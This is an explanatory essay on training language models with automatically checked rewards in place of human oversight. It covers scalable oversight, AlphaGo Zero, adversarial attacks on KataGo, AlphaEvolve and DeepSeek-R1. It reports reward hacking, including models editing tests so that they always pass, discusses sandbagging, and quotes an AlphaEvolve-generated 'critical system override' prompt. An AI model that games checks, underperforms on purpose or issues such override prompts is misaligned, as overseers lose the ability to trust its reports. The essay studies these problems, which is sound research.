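# Training AI on automatically checked code and mathematics instead of human oversight

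## The supervision problem and the claim about automatic checkers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by having a computer program, rather than a person, score their work. The program may compare a final number with an answer key, run code against tests, or check a formal proof line by line. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, names OpenAI's o1 (2024) and R1 (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the first successful uses of this method. The rest of the industry soon adopted it.

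Before RLVR became widely used, AI safety researchers were already asking how people can supervise a system whose work they can no longer judge. They had proposed several answers, most of which rely mainly on a human judge. Automatic checks may since have done more to address the problem than any of these proposals, though that depends largely on what counts as supervision.

### How a reward shapes a model

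In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it determines how probable each output is for a given input. In each round of training, the policy receives a question and produces several outputs, which differ because it picks words at random according to their probabilities. Each output then receives a number, called the reward. An update slightly changes the model's internal weights so that outputs with a high reward become more probable and the others less so, and the process repeats with the updated model. According to Lambert, RLVR can go over the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times.

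Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the objective as

J(θ) = E[R(q, a)]

where R is the reward, q a question, a an output from the policy with weights θ, and E the average over questions and outputs. To raise J, the training program works out, for each sampled output, which change of weights would make that output more probable. It multiplies this change by the output's advantage, meaning its reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for the same question. Suppose a model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one of −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The loop can strengthen only what the model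 already does now and then.

It will also strengthen anything that earns reward, true or false, so everything depends on where R comes from.

### Where human ratings give out

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, the reward comes indirectly from people. Raters compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices, and it scores outputs during training. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. A good explanation is clear, accurate, complete and helpful, but no formula determines how much of each it needs, so it is sensible to train on a learned estimate of human preference.

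The arrangement works as long as raters can tell good work from work that only looks good. For example, a rater who cannot do a hard integral might choose a wrong solution that is neatly laid out over a correct one that is untidy. After many such choices, the reward model gives high scores to neat layout, and training produces neat solutions whether or not the mathematics is right. Hiring more raters of the same ability does not help, because they make the same mistakes, which do not average out.

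In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike said that models do harder tasks as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where models' tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably. The volume of work can cause problems earlier. Yang and colleagues point out that human evaluation gets more expensive as models reason at greater length and act over more steps, even when a person can understand each step.

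Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising AI outputs that people can no longer judge unaided. The term also covers proposed methods for doing so. *Scalable Oversight*, an entry on an AI safety forum, lists debate and iterated amplification among these methods. In debate, two models argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, whose verdict sets the reward. The hope is that the debaters will expose specific flaws in each other's arguments until the dispute narrows to a claim small enough for the judge to settle. Iterated amplification combines answers to easier subquestions to supervise a model on a hard question. Developers train the model to match the combined result, then use the improved model to help with harder questions in the next round.

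*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the work such methods are for. An AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science, with an open-ended brief and some unstated requirements. For instance, the agent should not compute hundreds of statistics on subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one. An expert who reads only the finished paper could easily miss this, and it is hard to imagine a test suite that would catch every such lapse.

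### Checking and producing

RLVR avoids the need for a human judge by training on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Sudoku is the standard example. Solving a puzzle may take an hour of trial and error, but anyone can check the solution without knowing how the solver found it, by confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the grid matches the clues.

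Factoring shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes a little while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Cook (2024) observes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that with two primes of a thousand digits each, the check still takes a split second, while finding the primes is practically impossible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that the check hardly depends on who did the work. Even a superintelligent system trying to deceive a person could not trick them about the product of two numbers of reasonable size.

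Few tasks are like that. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples where checking is as hard as doing the task, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one's own. Verifying every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. Conceptual research is even harder to check, since there may be no experiment to run. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, also by Carlsmith, calls having humans think about it a "comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation".

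These tasks are hard to check for different reasons. In *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, Cleo Nardo objects to dividing tasks into easy and hard to check, and compares it to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A reader's comment on that post singles out tasks that are hard only because checking them is expensive, and predicts that AI will take them over much sooner than the rest. The diet belongs in this group because a long enough trial would answer the question, but a philosophical argument probably doesn't.

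People can also make a task easier to check by working on it beforehand. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics competition and a broad set of test cases for a programming exercise. Once these exist, a machine can grade any number of attempts. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", by which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Five properties make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely matches real quality, and the reward ranks solutions by degree. Wei's main evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which have the first four properties. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei also says, a benchmark without those properties would have struggled to become popular.

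### What it means to pass a check

Here, a checker is a program that accepts or rejects an output, and a judge is a person or model that assesses an output by reading it. Most checkers give an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the final number from the response, ignoring the reasoning before it, and gives a reward of 1 if the number is 77 and 0 otherwise.

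In another of Lambert's examples, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for n = 0, 1 and 10. Many different programs would be correct, which is why Lambert and the other researchers who coined the term RLVR dropped their first choice of name, which referred to "ground truth" rewards. But a function that returns 55 when n is 10 and otherwise returns n itself also passes all three tests, even though it doesn't compute Fibonacci numbers. This is a false positive, a wrong output that the checker or judge accepts. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats a failed check of this sort as evidence that a solution is wrong, but a passed one as a sign only that the check found none of the faults it tests for.

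*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that accepting a right answer reached by flawed steps is a false positive if the designers want valid reasoning, but not if they only want right answers. The survey defines two error rates: p, the share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts, and n, the share of right outputs that it rejects. If the errors depend only on whether the output is right, the training signal is multiplied by 1 − p − n. One study in the survey measured both rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, which leaves about 90% of the signal. A language model used as a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which leaves about 50%.

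A checker's error rate matters less than the pattern of its errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on MATH-500, against 76% with clean rewards. In another, researchers rigged a checker to accept wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A model can learn to write a word that triggers an error every time, but random errors give it no pattern to exploit. Earning reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, and these results are evidence against Lambert's remark that models are robust to over-optimization on mathematics and code.

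Judges are usually easier to game than automatic checkers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks rewards from learned judges below those from executable checks because a model acting as judge can be gamed. It cites work on a "reliability cliff", a sharp fall in agreement with the truth once a reward can no longer be checked mechanically.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

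The strong form of the claim is that automatic checkers have produced the largest gains in supervising strong models since 2024, larger than those from debate, amplification or any other method built around a judge. The weak form is that checkers have improved performance, but that these gains have little to do with supervision. On this reading, checkers avoided the supervision problem where it was easy and did nothing to solve it elsewhere.

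The best-known statement of the strong view comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in a review of the year that Willison (2025) excerpted in December 2025. Karpathy called RLVR the new major stage of training and credited it with "most of the capability progress of 2025" because it gave so much capability per dollar that it absorbed computing power meant for earlier stages. Less expected support comes from Li and colleagues, who are theorists of debate and include Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, who had worked on earlier debate protocols. Their 2026 paper begins by calling training environments with verifiable rewards "one of the core drivers of this progress".

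Both statements concern what models can do, and neither is a measurement. Li and colleagues add that automatic rewards get harder to design as tasks grow broader, and that many tasks are too subjective or fuzzy to do without human verification. The reward is also not the only source of the new abilities. As Lambert explains, models trained this way tend to write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer, and the extra computation at the time of use improves results too. RLHF also remains part of the training process. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the two methods as complementary, with human feedback still necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks.

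Whether an automatic checker replaces human supervision depends partly on whether anyone already knew the answer. When the checker uses an answer key, somebody has already solved the problem, and Yang and colleagues accordingly describe human influence as still present in the target attached to each task. The checker makes grading a million attempts cheaper and more consistent, but a patient expert could have given the same verdicts. A program that checks a factorization or a formal proof, however, can confirm a result that no person had found or could have judged by reading. This kind of checker does what scalable oversight was supposed to do, and the strong claim is most plausible where the training or the acceptance of the work relied on such checks.

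Checkable work, at least, may stay under human control, according to what Carlsmith calls the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis. It holds that if people can tell whether an output has the property they want, they can in most relevant cases train a capable model to produce such outputs. Carlsmith doubts that this is true of every checkable task. A model that deliberately avoided trying good solutions would never be rewarded for them, so training would have nothing to reinforce, just as when all eight attempts at a question fail.

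The two camps differ most over tasks that can't be checked. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, expects rapid progress on verifiable tasks, possibly past the best human experts, and thinks that progress on everything else must come from imitation or from generalization with "fingers crossed". Lambert is a little more hopeful and reports that gains carry over to new questions and to some domains outside the training. Carlsmith sketches a test for such transfer, using physics problems at three levels of difficulty, of which people can check the first two. Researchers would train a model on the first level, confirm that the skill carries over to the second, and infer that it will carry over to the third. The inference fails if the model can tell which problems people can check and behaves differently on the others.

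### Outcome signals among other routes to truth

Alignment researchers have compared scalable oversight with the history of science, in which communities have repeatedly discovered truths that none of their members knew beforehand. In an informal version of the comparison that circulates on their forums, outcome signals are only one of four mechanisms. An idea solves a practical problem or it doesn't, an experiment confirms a prediction or refutes it, and training on outcomes copies this directly. The second mechanism is peer review, which corresponds to training against a judge's opinion, including through debate. The third is people working for years on a question because they care about it and sharing what they find, which corresponds to letting a model think for a long time and training it on the result. The fourth is markets, where investors pay for an idea before its outcome is known,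 which would correspond to rewarding a model for ideas that shift good forecasts.

The comparison mostly favours the weak claim. Fields such as philosophy make progress without experiments, so outcome signals cannot be the only source of progress. Outcome signals also reward discovery without rewarding disclosure, since a company can profit from a truth and keep it secret. But the alternatives have problems too. The replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to hold up when other scientists repeated the work, suggests that people who optimize for reviewers' approval learn to please reviewers. Markets, meanwhile, work because an outcome eventually arrives. In discussion of the comparison, one researcher suggested that even a small supply of testable claims might keep reviewers and traders from converging on the same false beliefs, but had not yet tested this. If this is right,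 checkers also help keep methods that rely on judgement accurate on tasks the checkers cannot grade.

### Three questions for every case

The cases below range from board games to alignment research. A checker can succeed in one respect while failing in another, and three questions distinguish these respects.

The training signal is right if it rewards only the work that people wanted. For the Fibonacci function, this depends on whether the tests would catch a program that merely memorized three values. The relevant evidence is error rates and, most importantly, results on tests that were not used in training.

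A sound training signal does not settle whether people can accept finished work they could not judge themselves, since a model trained on well-tested exercises may go on to write a program for which no tests exist. Carlsmith distinguishes two grounds for confidence. People can examine the output, as when engineers measure how much electricity a new solar cell delivers, or they can trust the process, as when the cell comes from a company with a long record of making working ones. Most real confidence mixes the two, in proportions that depend on the producer. Tests that are good enough for a cell from an ordinary firm might not be enough for one from a superintelligent system that wanted to fool the testers. People can accept the factored number without trusting the process that produced it, so it is the ideal case to compare the others with.

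Passing tests doesn't show that a model behaves and reports honestly. A program can pass every test while the model's account of how it wrote the program is false, and a reward that depends only on the tests gives the model no incentive to correct that account. Li and colleagues warn that in slightly misconfigured environments, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass, and that some systems have gone on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to code. Carlsmith therefore thinks that people who examine outputs will also need to know something about how they were produced, to rule out faked data and interference with the measuring devices. Developers can withhold some measurements from training and check whether they agree with the rest, but Carlsmith admits that it is not clear what to do if they disagree.

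## Game and search systems scored by the rules of their task

The rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) determine who has won a finished game, so a program can work out the result without judging how well either side played. Designers of game programs therefore had a reliable outcome reward long before designers of language models did. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind used this reward to train programs that played all three games better than any person, and so better than anyone who might have supervised their moves.

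### Self-play and tree search

In March 2016, a version of AlphaGo that had learned partly by imitating human experts beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international Go titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and learned only from games against itself.

Its central component is a neural network that takes a board position s and outputs p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v, an estimate of the final result for the player whose turn it is. A v of 1 means a certain win, and −1 means a certain loss.

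The program does not simply play the network's most probable move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in 1,600 short simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. At each position along the way, a simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · p(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken move a from position s, the total visits are the sum of N(s, a) over all moves from s, Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high probability and few visits. It shrinks each time a move is visited, so the choice depends increasingly on Q. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the resulting v in the averages of all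 the moves that led there.

After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π, and picks its move from that. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network alone. Once the game is over, the program scores the final board and labels every position with the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

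(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls v towards the actual result, and the second is smallest when p equals π. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.1, but half of the simulations went through it. Then π for that move is 0.5, and the update raises p towards 0.5. The next search starts from better guesses and produces better targets, and the cycle repeats.

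After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used almost the same method but started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other games, with few changes, under the name AlphaZero. Chess and shogi allow draws, so the game outcome z can also be 0. The program no longer uses mirrored and rotated copies of each position, which are valid in Go but not in chess, where pawns move only forward. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports the full evaluation. The program played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer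 chess champion, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

### What people contributed

People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, the layout of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. They also designed its network and search. Training then ran without human intervention, and no one rated its moves.

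The scoring that people use in Go doesn't give a well-defined result if a game stops before the borders between territories are settled, which can easily happen when both sides play at random. The developers therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal version of the rules that a program can apply to any final board. Replacing a convention between players with a checker took some work, but they had to do it only once.

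Human ratings might have made AlphaGo Zero worse. Its developers also trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training, so a reward for playing like an expert would have favoured the weaker player. Yoshiharu Habu, the only person to have held all seven major shogi titles, said that some of AlphaZero's moves, such as bringing the king to the centre of the board, contradict shogi theory and look dangerous, so a judge scoring one move at a time would probably have marked them down.

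### Amplification without a referee

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on October 18, 2017, in a post by Silver and Hassabis (2017), *AlphaGo Zero*. The next day, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that AlphaGo Zero has the same structure as iterated amplification, the method he had developed. Both start with a fast but weak policy. A slower procedure calls this policy many times to reach a better decision than the policy could reach in a single call, and training then teaches the policy to produce the better decision directly.

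In Go, the slower procedure is tree search. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with search. A gap of only 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games. In amplification, the slower procedure is working on subquestions or giving the policy more time to think.

Christiano was interested in the comparison for safety reasons. The loop in AlphaGo Zero requires only a way to improve the current policy, not a reward that faithfully tracks what people care about. If developers could find an improvement step that also preserved the policy's aims, repeating it might produce a system that was both powerful and aligned. Christiano thought longer deliberation might be such a step, but did not think tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would be.

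The comparison breaks down over how mistakes are corrected. As one reader pointed out under the post, somebody eventually wins a game of Go, even if both sides move at random. If v is too high for some kind of position, the program will keep losing from there, and training will lower the estimate. But if a policy for answering medical questions is wrong about a drug's side effects, no outside result contradicts it. An answer that combines several of the policy's replies may contain the same error, training then makes the policy more likely to repeat it, and the next round consults the policy again.

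One commenter in the discussion accepted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. Another objected that amplification is grounded too, because at the lowest level a person must answer without consulting an assistant. That is true when developers collect training data, but it makes the whole process depend on human judgement of the small questions, whereas a simulated game always ends in a result.

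Another reader said the hardest challenge of the approach was making it safe to copy improved decisions into the network. A network can match the search on the positions in its training data and still choose differently on others. Scoring every game correctly doesn't prevent this, as later work on Go showed.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that learned mainly through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they did not play Go well. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders. In the cyclic attack, for example, KataGo's stones end up forming a ring, which it fails to protect until it is too late. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without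 further training, and human experts learned to carry it out consistently without a computer's help.

The adversaries really won and the rules scored their games correctly, so this was not reward hacking. The more likely explanation is that positions of this kind are very rare in self-play. Training improves a program's average result over the games it plays, and a blunder in a position it almost never reaches barely lowers that average. AlphaGo Zero's developers had added random noise to the move probabilities so that any move might be tried, but a few million games can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible positions in Go.

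Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, one of which replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer in case the convolutional design was the cause. Cyclic attacks still worked on all the defended versions, even though Go should be a favourable case for defence. The programs are far better than people on average, and a player loses nothing in ordinary games by also being hard to exploit.

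Supervising a policy is difficult because it keeps acting after training ends. Its record against ordinary opponents is good evidence of how it will do in ordinary games, but not against someone looking for its weak points. This matters less where people can check each result before using it, as in program search.

### Programs that compete for a score

In program search, a language model proposes a piece of code, a scoring program runs it, and the best-scoring code becomes the starting point for new proposals. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and took millions of samples from the model. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which concerns how many points fit in a many-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line, and better methods for packing items into bins. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can evolve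 files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples.

An AlphaEvolve user writes a simple starting program and an evaluation function that gives any candidate program one or more scores. The system shows the language model a successful program from its database, along with some others for inspiration. The model suggests an edit, the evaluation function scores the edited program, and the system stores the result. The language model's weights stay fixed, unlike those of AlphaGo Zero's network, so the improvement accumulates in the database. A bad suggestion wastes computing time and then drops out because of its low score.

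For most of the mathematical problems, the evolved program is a search method. It receives the best solution so far and a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the quality of the best solution it can reach. One slow call to the language model can thus start a search through millions of candidates, using little compute per candidate.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to a 4 × 4 matrix divided into four blocks, and again within the blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's scorer rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers to exclude small numerical errors,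 so anyone can confirm the new method by multiplying it out.

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubts that the result matters much. The published method uses complex numbers even if the original matrices are real, and one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the true count for real matrices lies between 50 and 144. Davis is similarly unsure of the importance of AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions, where the record was 592 and the known upper limit is 868. Neither objection challenges the correctness of the results. Davis also saw little reason to expect uses in science outside mathematics. DeepMind (2026) has since reported that AlphaEvolve designed circuits for its Willow quantum processor with a tenth of the error of earlier optimized ones.

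Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, expanded the list to 67 problems, both solved and unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of these, equalled it for 36 and fell short on eight. Some of the 36 probably had no room for improvement. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that a specialist might have needed a few months to get any one of the results, whereas the team took a day or two, often working outside its own fields. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type built outside Google, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

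### Loopholes in the scorer

Go's rules had been settled for centuries, but each of these problems needed a new scorer, and the first version often had gaps. In the blog post *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao (2025), a mathematician who took part in the project, describes a search for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The scorer accepted distances that agreed to many decimal places, so AlphaEvolve produced polygons with many corners in almost the same spot, where the differences in distance were too small for the scorer to detect.

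The team closed such gaps with exact arithmetic and with scores that assumed the worst wherever a measurement was uncertain. In the moving sofa problem, the aim is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. A scorer that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments might miss it passing through a wall between them, so the team counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known sofa and found new designs for variants of the problem, including a three-dimensional one.

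Another loophole arose when the task itself included language models. In a logic puzzle about a prize behind one of several doors, AlphaEvolve had to write questions for less capable models, which played characters who did not always tell the truth. The puzzle was supposed to require logic, but the easiest way to score well was to get the model to drop its role. Readers of Tao's post quoted one such question from the paper, which earned a perfect score. It begins by announcing that "a critical system override is now in effect" and orders the model to answer truthfully from then on.

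With these systems, people write the program that scores answers instead of judging the answers themselves. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem took at most a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led to valid solutions. Both could be true if most of the effort goes into learning to write good scorers, since Tao notes that the team could adapt many of its scorers to similar problems. Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its instructions came from users who knew the subject.

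A score can also leave the mathematical question open. For some problems the team wanted a construction that worked for infinitely many prime numbers, but the scorer could test only finitely many. One such problem was to make Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, as small as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a promising construction, Google's Deep Think model wrote a proof for it, and AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, translated the proof into a form that a computer could check. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

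## DeepSeek-R1 and training on mathematics answers

AlphaEvolve stores better programs in a database and leaves its language model unchanged. RLVR changes the model itself, so what the model learns from problems with an answer key may also help with problems that have none. DeepSeek's R1 made the method standard. Its mathematics training compared the model's final answers with known ones, and researchers have argued ever since about how much of the resulting ability came from the checker.

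### From Tülu 3 to R1

Researchers were training language models on whether their answers were right before the name RLVR existed. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* traces the practice to projects from 2022 and 2023 such as STaR, the "self-taught reasoner", which trained a model on its own written reasoning when that reasoning led to a right answer. These early projects either stayed small or improved models' mathematics and coding at the expense of other abilities.

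*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR in November. It describes a family of openly released models that the developers tuned first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with RLVR. In Lambert's account, the most important advance was that rewarding correct answers no longer harmed the model's performance on other tasks. OpenAI had announced o1 in September, with progress charts that omitted the amounts of computing power. In 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed description of its training, and Lambert lists 25 other notable reports on reasoning models from that year.

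### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained the model with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As in the basic method, an answer's advantage is its reward r minus the average for its group, meaning all the answers to the same question, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

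If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the rarer outcome more weight. In a group of eight answers, a single right one gets +2.65 and a single wrong one gets −2.65. The model still learns nothing from groups that are all right or all wrong. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a perfect checker, and that DAPO, a variant of the algorithm, filters them out. Developers therefore need questions that the current model gets right some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

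GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Let ρ be the new probability of a word in an answer, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The program adjusts the weights to raise the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the two limits with the nearer limit. If ε is 0.2, the program gains nothing by raising a word in a right answer above 1.2 times its old probability, or by lowering a word in a wrong answer below 0.8 times. This detail becomes important when the rewards are random.

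The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This prediction is hard when a model reasons at length, because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO needs no second network because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

### Training on checkers alone

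DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, starting from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to continue text. Developers usually begin by having such a model imitate worked solutions, but DeepSeek skipped this stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones.

In each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. One reward was for correctness, which a program checked by comparing the final answer with an answer key for mathematics and by running tests for code. A second, equally weighted reward was for marking off the reasoning from the final result. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

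The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers. On the 2024 problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, far above the average contestant's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The training used 512 graphics processors for about 198 hours. Renting them would have cost about $202,000, not counting the much larger cost of the base model.

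The model's answers also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model hardly ever used "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it often after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words), and both length and accuracy jumped.

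Guo and colleagues said they avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because such models are open to reward hacking in large training runs, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. They had evidence of reward hacking from training with a reward model for helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while the policy's results on programming contests fell.

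R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which its reward did not penalize. For R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and a final training stage that included learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because longer use might lead to reward hacking.

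The final model scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to open-ended requests, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. R1 needed almost nothing beyond checkers to learn mathematics, but it needed judges and examples to become a useful assistant. Many of the judgements came from a model rather than people, since DeepSeek-V3 chose the better answer in the pairs used to train the helpfulness model.

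### What the base model could already do

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, so it must have acquired its skill in training, but R1-Zero began with a model already pretrained on an enormous amount of text, including mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this pretraining lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones. Some web pages in the pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

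A higher score can therefore mean that a model has learned something new, or that it has become more reliable at something it could already do. To separate the two, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. This measures reliability when k is 1, but also counts solutions the model rarely finds when k is in the hundreds. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

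Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions. The team concluded that RLVR had made models better at choosing from their existing range of solutions, but had narrowed that range.

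With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so the team read the reasoning for the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong. For 24 of these, at least one answer had sound reasoning. The overall pattern was the same for code, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

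Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, could expand what a smaller model was able to do, even where direct RLVR on the smaller model had not. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every k.

### Replies to the sharpening view

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports some evidence for both answers. After accuracy seemed to have levelled off, another 2,000 training steps raised it from 30.0% to 40.8% by a lenient count, which the paper calls a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. A separate test used 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given up to 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29.

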